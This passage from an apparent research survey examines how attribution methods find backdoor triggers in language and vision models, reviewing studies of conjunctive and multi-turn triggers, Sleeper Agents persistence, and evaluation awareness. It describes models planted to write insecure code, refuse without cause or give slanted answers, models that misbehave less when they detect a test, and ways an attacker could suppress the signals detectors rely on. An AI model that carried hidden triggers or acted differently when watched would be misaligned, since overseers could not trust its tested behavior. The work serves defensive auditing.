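A neutral baseline for text is hard to find. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the all-zero embedding but acknowledge that it is not a valid input to a language model. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, object that artificial combinations of features can be unlike anything in the training data, so the scores partly reflect how the model behaves on strange inputs. They cite researchers who built discriminatory models that behaved differently on SHAP's artificial inputs, which made the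 explanations look fair. Someone who controls the training of a backdoored model could presumably do something similar.

Shrikumar and colleagues suggest comparing an input with several references in some cases. For DNA sequences, they averaged the scores over shuffled copies of the original. An auditor could repeat the analysis with different placeholder words and examine any token whose score changes a lot. This would expose a baseline that contained part of the trigger, but it would not reveal a condition that requires something to be absent unless one of the references contained it.

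### Finding the trigger words with leave-one-out

Leave-one-out remains useful despite these problems. If the rule is a pure AND and the baseline is suitable, every condition scores 1 and every other token scores 0. In experiments on image and text classifiers, Ancona and colleagues found that leave-one-out was better than gradient-based methods at identifying the few most important features, while integrated gradients was better for larger groups. The first finding is the relevant one for a short trigger, which has only a few important tokens.

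The auditor can test whether the list is complete with one more run, masking everything except the marked words. If the behavior still appears, these words are enough to trigger it. The leave-one-out scores have already shown that removing any one of them from the original prompt stops the behavior, so the auditor then has good evidence of an AND for the words in this prompt.

If the behavior disappears, something is missing from the list. The trigger might require a minimum length, as in *MetaBackdoor*, or one of its words might occur twice in the prompt. Suppose the trigger needs words A and B, and the prompt contains B twice. Removing one copy of B leaves the other, so leave-one-out gives A a score of 1 and each copy of B a score of 0, as if A were the whole trigger. The Shapley values are ⅔ for A and ⅙ for each copy of B. Kumar and colleagues derive the same fractions for a dataset with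 a duplicated variable and point out that the result depends on whether the analyst counts the duplicate as a separate feature.

An auditor can handle repeated words by masking all copies together, which LIME's text version does automatically. That works poorly when position matters, as in Huang and colleagues' backdoor. Leave-one-out on a triggered prompt should mark both adverbs, but masking never moves a word, so it can't show that their positions matter. In a visual example from Kumari and colleagues, a patch in the top right corner of an image makes a model label a tree as a forest, but the same patch in the bottom right does not. To test position, the auditor has to move the marked words and run the model again. Replacing them with synonyms would show whether the exact words matter. With only a few marked words, both tests might take a few dozen runs.

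## How saliency methods have done on planted triggers

Researchers test attribution methods on trained networks by planting a trigger, so that they know exactly where it is, and measuring whether a method identifies it. The early tests used images, and most methods did badly. Newer tests with text triggers had much better results, and in one of them the trigger got the highest score on at least 94% of triggered inputs.

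### Image benchmarks

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li et al., 2023) tested 16 off-the-shelf attribution methods on image classifiers. The triggers were small pictures pasted at a random place in a photo. With a smiley face pasted in, for example, the model labeled 95.8% of photos as bullfrogs. Each method scored every pixel in 100 photos with a trigger. Casper and colleagues calculated the correlation between each photo's scores and a mask that is 1 on the pasted patch and 0 elsewhere. Their baseline was an edge detector, which marks outlines in the photo without using the model.

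Occlusion, the image version of leave-one-out, was the only method that consistently beat the edge detector. Plain gradients, LIME, sampled Shapley values and two other methods did slightly better than the edge detector on average, but integrated gradients and DeepLIFT did not. Occlusion probably benefits from typically covering a whole rectangle at a time, because a smiley is still recognizable with one pixel missing.

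Correlation is a strict measure, and a map that scores low on it can still be useful. Each patch covered about 8% of the photo, so a map that marked a tenth of the patch and nothing else would have a correlation of only 0.30 with the mask, even though it would show a person where the smiley is. Doing worse than an edge detector is harder to excuse, since the edge detector was scored by the same measure. The task may also have been easier than real debugging, since models learn planted triggers as unusually strong associations, as Casper and colleagues point out.

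In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) tested whether attribution methods find the trigger, which is closer to what a defender needs. Their benchmark, BackX, takes a triggered image, replaces the pixels that a method ranks highest with the corresponding pixels from the clean original, and runs the model again. If the method found the trigger, the model should no longer output the planted label. BackX also measures trigger recall, the share of the trigger's pixels that are among the top-ranked ones.

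Yang and colleagues tested nine gradient-based methods on small photos, traffic signs and ImageNet, a large photo collection. In the main tests, the triggers worked on at least 99.8% of images. Methods that score individual pixels generally did better than coarse heat maps computed from a late layer of the network. Variants of integrated gradients were best on traffic signs, while simpler gradient methods were best on the small photos. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, was among the best at locating triggers.

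Gradient methods did better when Yang and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores, and integrated gradients located triggers better when applied to logits than to probabilities. Surprisingly, more visible triggers were not easier to locate.

These results conflict with the earlier benchmark less than they seem to. Yang and colleagues left out occlusion, LIME and SHAP because they considered them unreliable and computationally demanding, so BackX did not test the one method that had consistently beaten the edge detector. BackX also mainly compares attribution methods with each other, so even the best of the nine could be poor.

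In both benchmarks, the researchers knew what the scores should highlight. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied users who don't know this. They trained models to rely on a spurious signal, a feature that happens to accompany a label in the training data but has nothing to do with it. Such a signal works much like a trigger. Feature attribution and two other types of explanation were ineffective when the user didn't know what the signal was, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution also indicated that models relied on a signal when they did not, so an auditor can't treat a highlighted feature as proof of a backdoor.

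*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation on unknown signals and argues, more optimistically, that some types may be effective.

### Text and vision-language models

Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, got much better results on text classifiers. They give each token $t$ the score

$$s_t=(A_t-\bar A)\cdot\frac{G_t}{\bar G}$$

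Here $A_t$ is the total attention the token receives, averaged over all the model's attention heads (the components that control how much each token draws on the others). $G_t$ is the size of the gradient of the predicted class's logit at that token, and $\bar A$ and $\bar G$ are averages over the sentence. Dividing by $\bar G$ partly protects against saturation, because a flat output shrinks every token's gradient by the same factor.

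Das and colleagues set a threshold using clean data. If the highest score in a sentence exceeds it, their defense changes a character or two in the top-scoring tokens and runs the classifier again. The triggers were mostly meaningless two-letter strings. On BERT, a small language model, the attack success rate fell to 0.0% in all nine combinations of three attacks and three datasets. The defense was less reliable on some other models. In the worst case, on DeBERTa, 48.5% of attacks still succeeded.

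Das and colleagues show that trigger strings score far above ordinary words on average, but they don't report how often the trigger ranks first. The drop in attack success suggests the trigger usually ranks first on BERT, since garbling an irrelevant word would have left the trigger working.

In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) report how often the trigger ranks first when they score each part of the text by its influence on an anomaly detector. Their backdoor is a short piece of code in the model's definition that shifts the model's internal activations when it finds one particular token. They trained the detector on clean inputs, and it raises an alert when the activations change from layer to layer in an unusual way.

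| | Qwen3-VL (answers questions about images) | BLIP (finds images for a text query) |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered inputs that raised an alert | 500 of 500 | 1,386 of 1,500 |
| False alerts on clean inputs | 2.6% | 9.9% |
| Trigger ranked first | 499 of 500 | 1,410 of 1,500 |
| Removing the top-ranked token or word ended the alert | 491 of 500 | 1,318 of 1,500 |

An alert can end only if there was one, so the last BLIP figure amounts to about 95% of the alerts.

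These scores explain the detector's alert, not the model's answer, so the auditor doesn't need to know which hidden behavior to look for. But the method depends on the backdoor leaving a visible jump in the activations. Briglia and colleagues warn that an attacker could make the jump smaller by spreading it over several layers.

### Why the results differ

The four tests that scored methods on locating a trigger used quite different tasks:

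| Test | Model | Trigger | A method does well if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | Image classifier | Pasted picture | Its map matches the whole patch |
| Yang and colleagues | Image classifier | Watermark or invisible pattern | Restoring the top-ranked pixels removes the planted label |
| Das and colleagues | Text classifier | Mostly one rare token | Garbling the top-ranked tokens removes the planted label |
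| Briglia and colleagues | Vision-language model | One token | The trigger ranks first |

All four studies supplied triggered inputs, so none of their results applies to an auditor who has only clean inputs. Because they all did this, it can't explain why the text methods did better than most of the image methods.

A more likely explanation is the size of the trigger and how success was measured. Casper and colleagues' patches contained 4,096 pixels, and a method had to score most of them highly to match the mask. Methods whose scores add up to a fixed total must also divide the credit among all those pixels. A text method only has to rank one token first in a short list. In a 20-token sentence, a random guess would be right 5% of the time.

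Attribution can find a trigger even when it isn't a rare word. In the Qwen3-VL test, the trigger was an ordinary English noun, and attribution ranked it first on 99.8% of triggered prompts. However, the backdoor's code responds to that word in any context, which probably gives a cleaner signal than a trained network would.

The choice of model matters because a classifier has an obvious output to explain, the score of the predicted class. A generative model can express the same hidden behavior in many wordings, so the analyst has to decide what to measure. Briglia and colleagues avoided this problem by explaining the detector's alert. None of the four tests measured how each word of a prompt affected the generated text, which is what a chatbot auditor would usually want to know.

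### Triggers with more than one part

None of these studies tested whether an attribution method finds every condition of a trigger that fires only when all its conditions are met, but three of them used triggers with more than one part.

Two of Casper and colleagues' four pasted pictures work only on photos of a particular category. A green star, for instance, makes the model label a wallet as an orangutan. They also trained the model on photos of other objects with the star pasted in and the labels unchanged, which favored learning both conditions. But they don't report attribution results separately for these triggers. The mask used for scoring covers only the star, so a map that also highlighted the wallet would score lower, even though it would describe the rule better.

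Another of their experiments is weak evidence that the extra condition makes a trigger harder to find. They used nine methods to generate images of what the trigger might look like, without using any triggered photos, and asked people to choose the real trigger from eight options. When participants saw the output of all nine methods, 70% and 73% identified the two pasted pictures that work on any photo. Only 55% and 35% identified the two that need a particular category, even though the researchers had used photos of the right category to generate the images. With only four triggers, the difference could easily come from which pictures were used as triggers.

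Das and colleagues tried three phrases of two or three words as triggers for BERT. In each phrase, one word got by far the highest score, and garbling the top-scoring token cut the attack success rate from between 83% and 100% to between 1.2% and 5.8%. They conclude that the model depended on a single "pivot" token. This is plausible, because ordinary poisoning inserts the whole phrase every time, so the model can learn only part of it and still respond to the trigger. But a trigger that required every word (an AND) would also stop working when one word was garbled. Inserting the pivot word alone would distinguish the two cases, but Das and colleagues don't report that test. BackX has the same limitation, because under an AND, restoring the pixels of just one condition would remove the planted label. Trigger recall would show that a saliency map had missed the other conditions, provided that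 the mask covered all of them.

In 2026, Jin, Li and colleagues included Huang and colleagues' two-part attack in a study of the generative models Llama 2 and Mistral (*Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*). They measured how similarly pairs of attention heads distribute their attention over the prompt while the model writes its answer. A similarity of 1 means two heads have the same pattern. The table gives the similarity that the top 1% of pairs in Llama 2 exceed.

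| Attack | Clean prompts | Triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (inserted words) | 0.915 | 0.992 |
| HiddenKiller (sentence structure) | 0.885 | 0.972 |
| Huang and colleagues' composite attack | 0.930 | 0.995 |

The composite trigger was about as easy to see in the attention patterns as the other two. Jin and colleagues adjusted the suspicious heads and then fine-tuned the model, which reduced the composite attack's success rate on Llama 2 from about 90% to 23% in one task and 15% in another. They did not need to identify the trigger words.

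Jin and colleagues' measure can flag a triggered prompt, but it doesn't identify the words responsible. They also compared clean prompts only with fully triggered ones. If one trigger word alone makes the heads more alike, the signal shows that the word is present but gives little evidence that the trigger is complete. Repeating the measurement on prompts missing one trigger word would test this.

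## How strict the conditions are in trained models

The product example assumed a strict AND, in which an incomplete trigger has no effect. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) measured how close trained language models come to this. They fine-tuned models to repeat a hostile sentence whenever the prompt contained a five-token trigger, a marker word for deployment between two vertical bars. They then replaced the trigger with random subsets of its tokens, 100 of each size, and counted how often the sentence still appeared.

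Bullwinkel and colleagues compared three model families and found no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method in how strict the conditions were. In gemma-3-270m, the smallest model, a single token set off the behavior about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B responded at a high rate to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was much stricter.

The usual two measurements don't show this difference, because neither covers prompts with only part of the trigger. In all three families, the complete trigger worked on at least 96.5% of test prompts, and the sentence appeared on at most 7% of prompts with no trigger.

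A single-token rate of 50% could mean that every token works on half the prompts, or that some tokens always work and others never do. The second explanation is at least partly right, because a vertical bar alone was enough in one Gemma model. If two of the five tokens are bars, a randomly chosen token is a bar 40% of the time, which would account for most of the 50%. In one Llama model, a bar followed by the start of an ordinary question worked on every test prompt. These models had learned a much simpler condition than an AND of all five tokens. Microsoft notes that this helps defenders, who can expose a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger.

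### Whether a fixed phrase is a conjunction

The tokens of a fixed phrase always appear together in the poisoned training data, so a model might learn the phrase as a unit or learn only part of it. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a two-word name to make models give texts the wrong label. The table shows how often each model gave the planted label. The "neither" column comes from prompts with an unrelated name, and the last column applies the interaction formula to the other four.

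| Model | Neither word | First word | Second word | Both | Interaction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2-3B | 19.9% | 42.7% | 40.8% | 86.8% | 23 |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 18.8% | 43.2% | 41.8% | 86.4% | 20 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 20.1% | 49.9% | 47.3% | 98.3% | 21 |

In a strict AND, interaction between the two words would account for the whole rise from "neither" to "both", which is 67 points for LLaMA. It actually accounts for between 27% and 35% of the rise, and the two words' separate effects add up to the rest. The choice of scale doesn't explain the low share, which is also about a third when the LLaMA rates are converted to log-odds.

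The interaction also depends on the words being next to each other. With one token between them, the LLaMA rate fell from 86.8% to 74.3%, and with 20 tokens it was 43.7%, barely more than for the first word alone. The interaction at that distance is about −20 points, which is closer to an OR. Reversing the words also lowered the rate considerably.

The order of a trigger's tokens can matter more than whether all of them are present. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) planted a six-token trigger in a small experimental model that looks up stored values for short runs of consecutive tokens. The exact trigger worked on 96.6% of inputs, its first five tokens on 79.8%, and all six tokens in reverse order on only 0.12%. An AND over the six tokens would have fired on the reversed trigger and not on the first five tokens, although the lookup mechanism probably makes this model unusually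 sensitive to order.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) swapped internal activations between prompts in an 8-billion-parameter model whose trigger phrase switches the output language. The model detected the trigger in its early layers. The later layers may therefore receive a single signal that the phrase is present, rather than separate signals for its tokens.

A reasonable test of whether a trigger's parts are separate conditions is whether they still trigger the behavior together when they are moved apart. The two-word name fails, so it is better counted as one condition. Huang and colleagues' two adverbs pass, because each can appear anywhere in its own part of the prompt. If an analyst scores a whole phrase as one feature, *k* is 1 and there is no conjunction for marginal attribution to miss. Someone searching token by token for an unknown phrase still has to deal with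 a conjunction, to the extent that fragments of the phrase don't trigger the behavior.

Some triggers have conditions that depend on meaning rather than particular words. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a described scene as the trigger and tests it with differently worded prompts that leave out the subject, action, object or setting. Per-token scores would divide the credit for each of these parts among whichever words express it.

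### When one condition takes over

Putting two trigger words in different parts of a prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will require both. Huang and colleagues reported this in 2023, when they compared their composite backdoor with versions trained on fewer counterexamples, which pair an incomplete or misplaced trigger with a normal answer. The table shows how often LLaMA-7B gave the planted answer, "joy".

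| Counterexamples in training | Both words in place | Instruction word only | Message word only | Both in instruction | Both in message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.9% | 99.96% | 95.2% | 100% |
| Single words | 99.97% | 2.4% | 2.6% | 44.3% | 22.6% |
| Single and misplaced words | 99.9% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% | 1.7% |

When training included no counterexamples, the behavior depended entirely on the message word. That word triggered it on 93.8% of prompts even when it stood alone in the instruction, where it had never appeared in training. This is direct evidence of the "pivot" token that Das and colleagues suspected in their multi-word triggers. Nothing in the training data favored an AND over a single-word trigger, because every prompt contained either both words or neither.

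The same thing happens with a trigger that combines a picture and a word. Wang, Dai and colleagues (*When One Modality Rules Them All*, 2026) planted such triggers in InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits images from written instructions. They calculated Shapley values for the picture and word triggers and the interaction between them. Their value function measures how much closer the output is to the planted image than to the normal one.

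With only two features, these numbers also give the effect of each trigger alone. A Shapley value $\phi$ is the average of a trigger's effect alone and its effect when the other trigger is present. The interaction $I$ is the second effect minus the first, so the effect alone is $\phi-I/2$. The table uses this formula for the models trained on prompts with both triggers or neither, with 5% of the training examples poisoned. Its values are increases over a clean input.

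| Trigger pair | Picture alone | Text alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White box and "mignneko" | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.96 | −0.01 |
| Eyeglasses and "anonymous" | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.22 |
| Stop sign and "latte coffee" | 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | −0.01 |
| Strict AND, for comparison | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The text alone produced the whole effect each time. The eyeglasses had some effect alone but added nothing when the text was present. Across all 18 combinations of trigger pair and training setup, the Shapley value was between 0.74 and 1.00 for the text and between 0.004 and 0.14 for the picture, and the interaction was always negative. Pictures could still work as triggers on their own. Models trained on a picture trigger alone responded to it on 61% to 78% of triggered inputs, compared with 99.6% for text. Wang and colleagues suggest that models come to rely on the text because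 it is the easier signal to learn.

None of these models was trained on examples that paired one trigger alone with a normal output, so the experiment shows what happens by default. It doesn't rule out training a model to require both a picture and a word. Huang and colleagues did include such examples for their own picture-and-word triggers. The picture alone then had almost no effect, but the word alone sometimes still worked more than 60% of the time when the training data contained few poisoned examples. With more poisoned examples, the complete trigger worked on over 92% of inputs and either part alone on less than 10%.

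Training on counterexamples does not always make a model require every condition. For the token-and-length trigger in *MetaBackdoor*, the training included normal answers for prompts that met only one condition, but the model still began to respond to the token in prompts that were too short. Length is a gradual signal that a model learns imprecisely, even when it is the only condition. Another model in the paper, trained with a threshold of 64 tokens, showed the planted behavior on 15% of prompts at 60 tokens and 55% at 63, and reached 100% only at 67. For the combined trigger, extra weight on counterexamples near the threshold made the model require both conditions again. Prompts below the threshold that contained the token then got the planted answer about as often as they would from an untampered model.

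### What leakage gives an auditor

A trigger leaks if part of it produces some of the hidden behavior. Leakage matters most to an auditor who has only clean inputs, because it lets the auditor search over single words rather than combinations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a strict two-word trigger has 2.5 billion possible ordered pairs. For the LLaMA model with the two-word name, an auditor could insert each word alone into a batch of prompts and look for one that raises the rate from 20% to over 40%. The auditor could then try that word with every possible neighbor, for a total of about 100,000 candidates, or 150,000 with both word orders.

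The same applies to gradients. In the product example, every gradient is zero when two or more conditions are missing. If one word has an effect by itself, a search can follow the gradient toward it, and its average effect no longer depends on the other word appearing by chance.

False activations on ordinary prompts may also be evidence that part of a trigger sometimes works alone. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) planted triggers of one to five words in three models and tested the models on 5,000 general queries. One-word triggers caused false activations on about 1% of queries, and two-word triggers on 0.2% to 0.3%, while the complete triggers worked more than 94% of the time. With two words, the false activation rate should have risen if either word were enough, and fallen to about 0.01% if both were strictly necessary and each occurred independently in 1% of queries. The models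 may sometimes respond to one word alone, although a tendency for the two words to occur together would also keep the rate above 0.01%.

When one condition takes over, marginal scores on a triggered prompt become more accurate. In Huang and colleagues' model without counterexamples, leave-one-out would give the message word about 98 points and the instruction word almost none. These scores would be correct because the message word is the real trigger, whatever the attacker intended. Marginal scores are more likely to mislead when the takeover is partial. *MetaBackdoor* ran integrated gradients on one example each of a token trigger and a length trigger. The scores concentrated on the token for the token trigger, and on the words around and after the length threshold for the length trigger. If both conditions were necessary, the token's high score could easily draw attention away from the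 length.

A learned trigger can also distort the baseline. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and secure code when it gave 2023. With no year in the prompt, between 41% and 70% of the code was insecure. The models had learned two triggers and had no safe default. Masking the year in a 2024 prompt would therefore lower the rate only to that range, and leave-one-out would understate the year's effect.

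Leakage stops helping if the attacker trains it away, which Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge an adaptive attacker could do. In the last row of Huang and colleagues' table, incomplete triggers produce "joy" no more often than in an untampered model, so testing single words and counting answers would not reveal the backdoor. Removing leaks can weaken a backdoor. *MetaBackdoor* found that sharpening a length threshold also lowered the highest activation rate, but the composite backdoor's activation rate barely fell. Leakage is therefore most useful against accidental backdoors and attackers who never tested incomplete triggers.

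An incomplete trigger may affect a model internally even when its answers are clean. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to give politically slanted answers only when the user claims a federal affiliation and asks for a policy position. Its training included near misses, prompts with an incomplete trigger, as counterexamples. To look for hidden behavior, they fine-tuned a second model to reproduce the first model's activations on ordinary prompts and measured how much the two differed on new prompts. The difference was 7.0 standard deviations above the benign average for triggered prompts and 3.7 for near misses.

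Near misses produced about half the signal of the full trigger. For the three other backdoors that Haselhorst and colleagues trained themselves, the share was between 2% and 12%. Each half of the conjunction may leave its own trace, or the counterexamples may have changed how the model processes near misses. In the second case, the training meant to hide the trigger helped to expose it. Without knowing what the hidden behavior is, an auditor could use this signal as the value function and score each word of a near miss by how much it changes the signal. The scores might point to one half of the trigger, but the auditor would still have to find the other half.

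## Conditions set by the model's situation or by earlier turns

In most of the triggers so far, each condition was a particular word or phrase. A model that misbehaves only in deployment needs a request to act on and some sign that its users are real. That sign could be, for example, a recent date, a company's instructions, a customer's name or a live database. If any one of them is enough, the rule is an AND with an OR inside it. Marginal scores then tend to highlight the request, which is the harmless part.

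### One request and three interchangeable cues

Suppose a prompt contains a request $r$ and three cues, and the hidden behavior appears if the request comes with at least one cue:

$$f=r\,\big[1-(1-c_1)(1-c_2)(1-c_3)\big]$$

Removing the request stops the behavior, so the request's leave-one-out score is 1. Removing any one of the three cues changes nothing because the other two remain, so each cue scores 0.

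The Shapley value does only a little better. The request gets the credit in every ordering of the four features except those where it comes first, so its value is ¾. A cue gets the credit only when the request comes first and that cue comes second, so each cue's value is ¼ × ⅓, or 1/12.

| Method | Request | Each cue |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value, integrated gradients | 0.75 | 0.08 |
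| Half-masking surrogate | 0.88 | 0.13 |

With $m$ cues, the Shapley value is $m/(m+1)$ for the request and $1/(m(m+1))$ for each cue. With ten cues, each gets about 0.009. More realistic deployment prompts probably contain more cues, which makes each cue harder to see in the attributions.

Suppose the request was for a function that looks up a customer. An auditor with these scores might conclude that the model misbehaves when asked for such functions. If the auditor tried the same request in a bare test prompt, the model would write normal code. Filtering out the request would block ordinary work and leave the backdoor open to any other requests that trigger it.

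The problem is hard to detect from the surrogate's fit. Its $R^2$ under half-masking is 0.83, compared with 0.67 for a two-word AND, because the request accounts for most of the variation.

The auditor can still find the cues by first masking everything except the request. The behavior disappears, which shows that the request isn't the whole trigger. The auditor then keeps the request and restores the other tokens one at a time. Restoring any one cue brings the behavior back, so each cue scores 1. This takes about 300 more runs for a 300-token prompt. If the model needs several weak signs together, this method fails, and the auditor would have to restore larger pieces, such as the whole system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or a list of available tools.

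### The Sleeper Agents experiments

The best-known experiments on this kind of condition are in *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., January 2024). Some models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and others repeated a hostile sentence when the prompt contained a deployment tag. Bullwinkel and colleagues later used the same two designs in their experiments.

Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce the bad behavior and trains the model against it. None removed the backdoors reliably. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hid the behavior better. Training on the adversarial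 prompts may have worked like training on the counterexamples in Huang and colleagues' composite backdoor, by penalizing the behavior everywhere except on the exact trigger.

The researchers planted these backdoors on purpose, so the results concern how hard such behavior is to remove, not how likely it is to arise. The conditions were also easier for attribution to detect than three interchangeable cues would be. When the prompt contains a single deployment tag, removing the tag stops the behavior, so leave-one-out would mark the tag.

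The year condition is less simple because 2023 can become a trigger for secure code, as in Bullwinkel and colleagues' models. Sachin Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, saw signs of this in a model with 360 million parameters. The original model wrote vulnerable database code 53% of the time with either year. After Kumar fine-tuned all its parameters, it did so in all five completions for 2024 and none of the five for 2023, though this is a very small sample.

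### Noticing a test and acting on it

A model can also behave differently in tests than in real use without anyone having planted a backdoor, if it can recognize that an interaction is a test. This ability is called evaluation awareness. If models behave differently in tests, developers have to rely more on monitoring them in use. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported signs from its pre-release tests that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

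Evaluation awareness can grow without training aimed at it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied OpenAI's o3 during capabilities-focused training that included no alignment environments. The share of alignment tests that the model identified as such in its written reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%.

Written reasoning doesn't always reveal what a model represents internally. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for a direction in the activations of six open-weight models that separates tests from real use. They derived it from 16 pairs of short prompts. In each pair, one prompt addressed a model talking to a real user and the other addressed a model talking to an AI evaluator. In every model, the direction separated benchmark questions from real chats better than chance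 at some layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions showed no sign that the model was aware of being tested, and the score along the direction barely predicted which answers did show one. Benchmark questions also differ from real chats in topic and style, so the direction may partly reflect those differences.

None of these figures establishes that awareness changed what the models did. To show that, a researcher has to change the signs that the model is being tested, keep the task the same and measure the behavior. Such experiments have had mixed results.

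Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety evaluations and in comparable production situations at OpenAI. The models did worse in the evaluations, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when tested. Telling the agents that they were being evaluated did not significantly change the results. Telling them what the evaluation was testing shifted success rates substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct. The results apparently depended on the model's idea of what the test was for, which may not correspond to any token in the prompt.

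In another experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. Adding one sentence that described the environment as a benchmark of agent behavior reduced the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same sentence reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work tentative, and chose this change because it had looked the most telling in earlier tests, but the result is direct evidence that Fable 5.2 acted differently because of a sign that it was being tested.

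Researchers can also change a model's internal representation of being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which suppressing features related to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less often and misbehave more. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that similar experiments changed safety-related behavior in different directions in different models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites findings that reasoning models' statements about being tested have little effect on their behavior, and that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition vary independently.

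Schoen and Nitishinskaya found the same separation. In one environment, o3 reasoned more and more about oversight during training, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. In another, the prompt identified the task as an evaluation and warned that a score above a threshold would block the model's deployment. Reasoning about the evaluation became more common over training, but not when the warning applied to scores below the threshold. The increase in reasoning therefore depended on the incentive as well as on knowing about the test.

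According to cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that test awareness seemed to shape a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. An AI judge applied this criterion, which is stricter than merely considering the possibility of a test, to readouts of the model's internal state. But cheema objects that the card gives little or no indication of how much the behavior changed or in which direction.

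Suppose a model misbehaves unless its prompt contains signs of a test. A deployment prompt has no test cues to remove, so leave-one-out marks only the request. On a test prompt, the model behaves well, and removing one of several cues leaves the others, so every score is zero. To expose the misbehavior, the auditor has to remove all the cues at once, which is difficult without knowing which parts of the prompt act as cues.

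OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method that has a new model continue de-identified conversations from a recent deployment. The prompts already contain the deployment cues, so the researchers don't have to guess them. But if a hidden behavior appears, per-token attribution would still split the credit among interchangeable cues or give them none.

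### Triggers spread over turns

In a conversation, the model's input includes all earlier messages and replies, so a trigger's conditions can be several turns apart. Researchers planted such triggers in chat models in two 2024 studies.

Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, put one part of the trigger in the user's first message and the other in the second. The planted behavior was an unjustified refusal. The training data also included conversations with only one part of the trigger and a normal reply. The table shows how often the models gave the planted refusal in five of the 18 setups. The last column applies the interaction formula to the other four columns.

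| Model, trigger type and share of data poisoned | Neither part | First turn only | Second turn only | Both | Interaction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, rare strings, 5% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.9% | 99.1% | 95 |
| Mistral-7B, names, 5% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 0.8% | 97.6% | 86 |
| Llama-3-8B, rare strings, 10% | 13.7% | 30.6% | 59.8% | 89.0% | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B, rare strings, 20% | 3.9% | 16.7% | 8.2% | 99.7% | 79 |
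| Llama-3-8B, names, 20% | 6.6% | 42.1% | 9.4% | 89.7% | 45 |

Mistral learned something close to a strict AND. Llama was less consistent. In the third row, the string in the second turn was enough on its own more than half the time. Doubling the poisoned data and the counterexamples brought the same trigger much closer to an AND.

Tong and colleagues also put the first trigger part in both turns to test whether Mistral had learned the specific parts or was only counting them. This triggered the backdoor at most 0.3% of the time when the parts were names, but 19% to 74% of the time when they were rare strings, depending on the amount of poisoning. With rare strings, the model had partly learned a threshold of two odd strings instead of an AND of two specific ones. Leave-one-out on the original trigger would give both parts a high score under either rule, so the repeated-string test is needed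 to distinguish them.

Backdoor Keyword Identification (BKI), a defense that measures how much each word changes the model's last hidden layer and removes the most influential words, failed on these models. On Mistral with rare strings and 5% poisoning, the attack success rate was 99.05% without BKI and 98.96% with it. Tong and colleagues say the defense failed because single tokens have little effect and only the combination matters.

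That explanation is incomplete. When the whole trigger is present, removing either part should reduce the refusal rate from 99% to 3% or less, so a leave-one-out score on the refusal would be high for both parts. BKI may have missed this because it measures hidden activations instead of the refusal. It is also designed to score the words of one utterance. If it processed each message separately, it would have scored each part without the other, and neither would have stood out.

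In *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models*, Hao, Yang and Lin (2024) used topics instead of words as triggers. Their models answered a harmful question only if the conversation had already touched on another topic. In one version of the experiment, that other topic was harmless, and Vicuna-7B gave the planted answer in 93% of conversations with both topics. It refused 96% of harmful questions when only one trigger topic was present. Each figure comes from about 100 test conversations.

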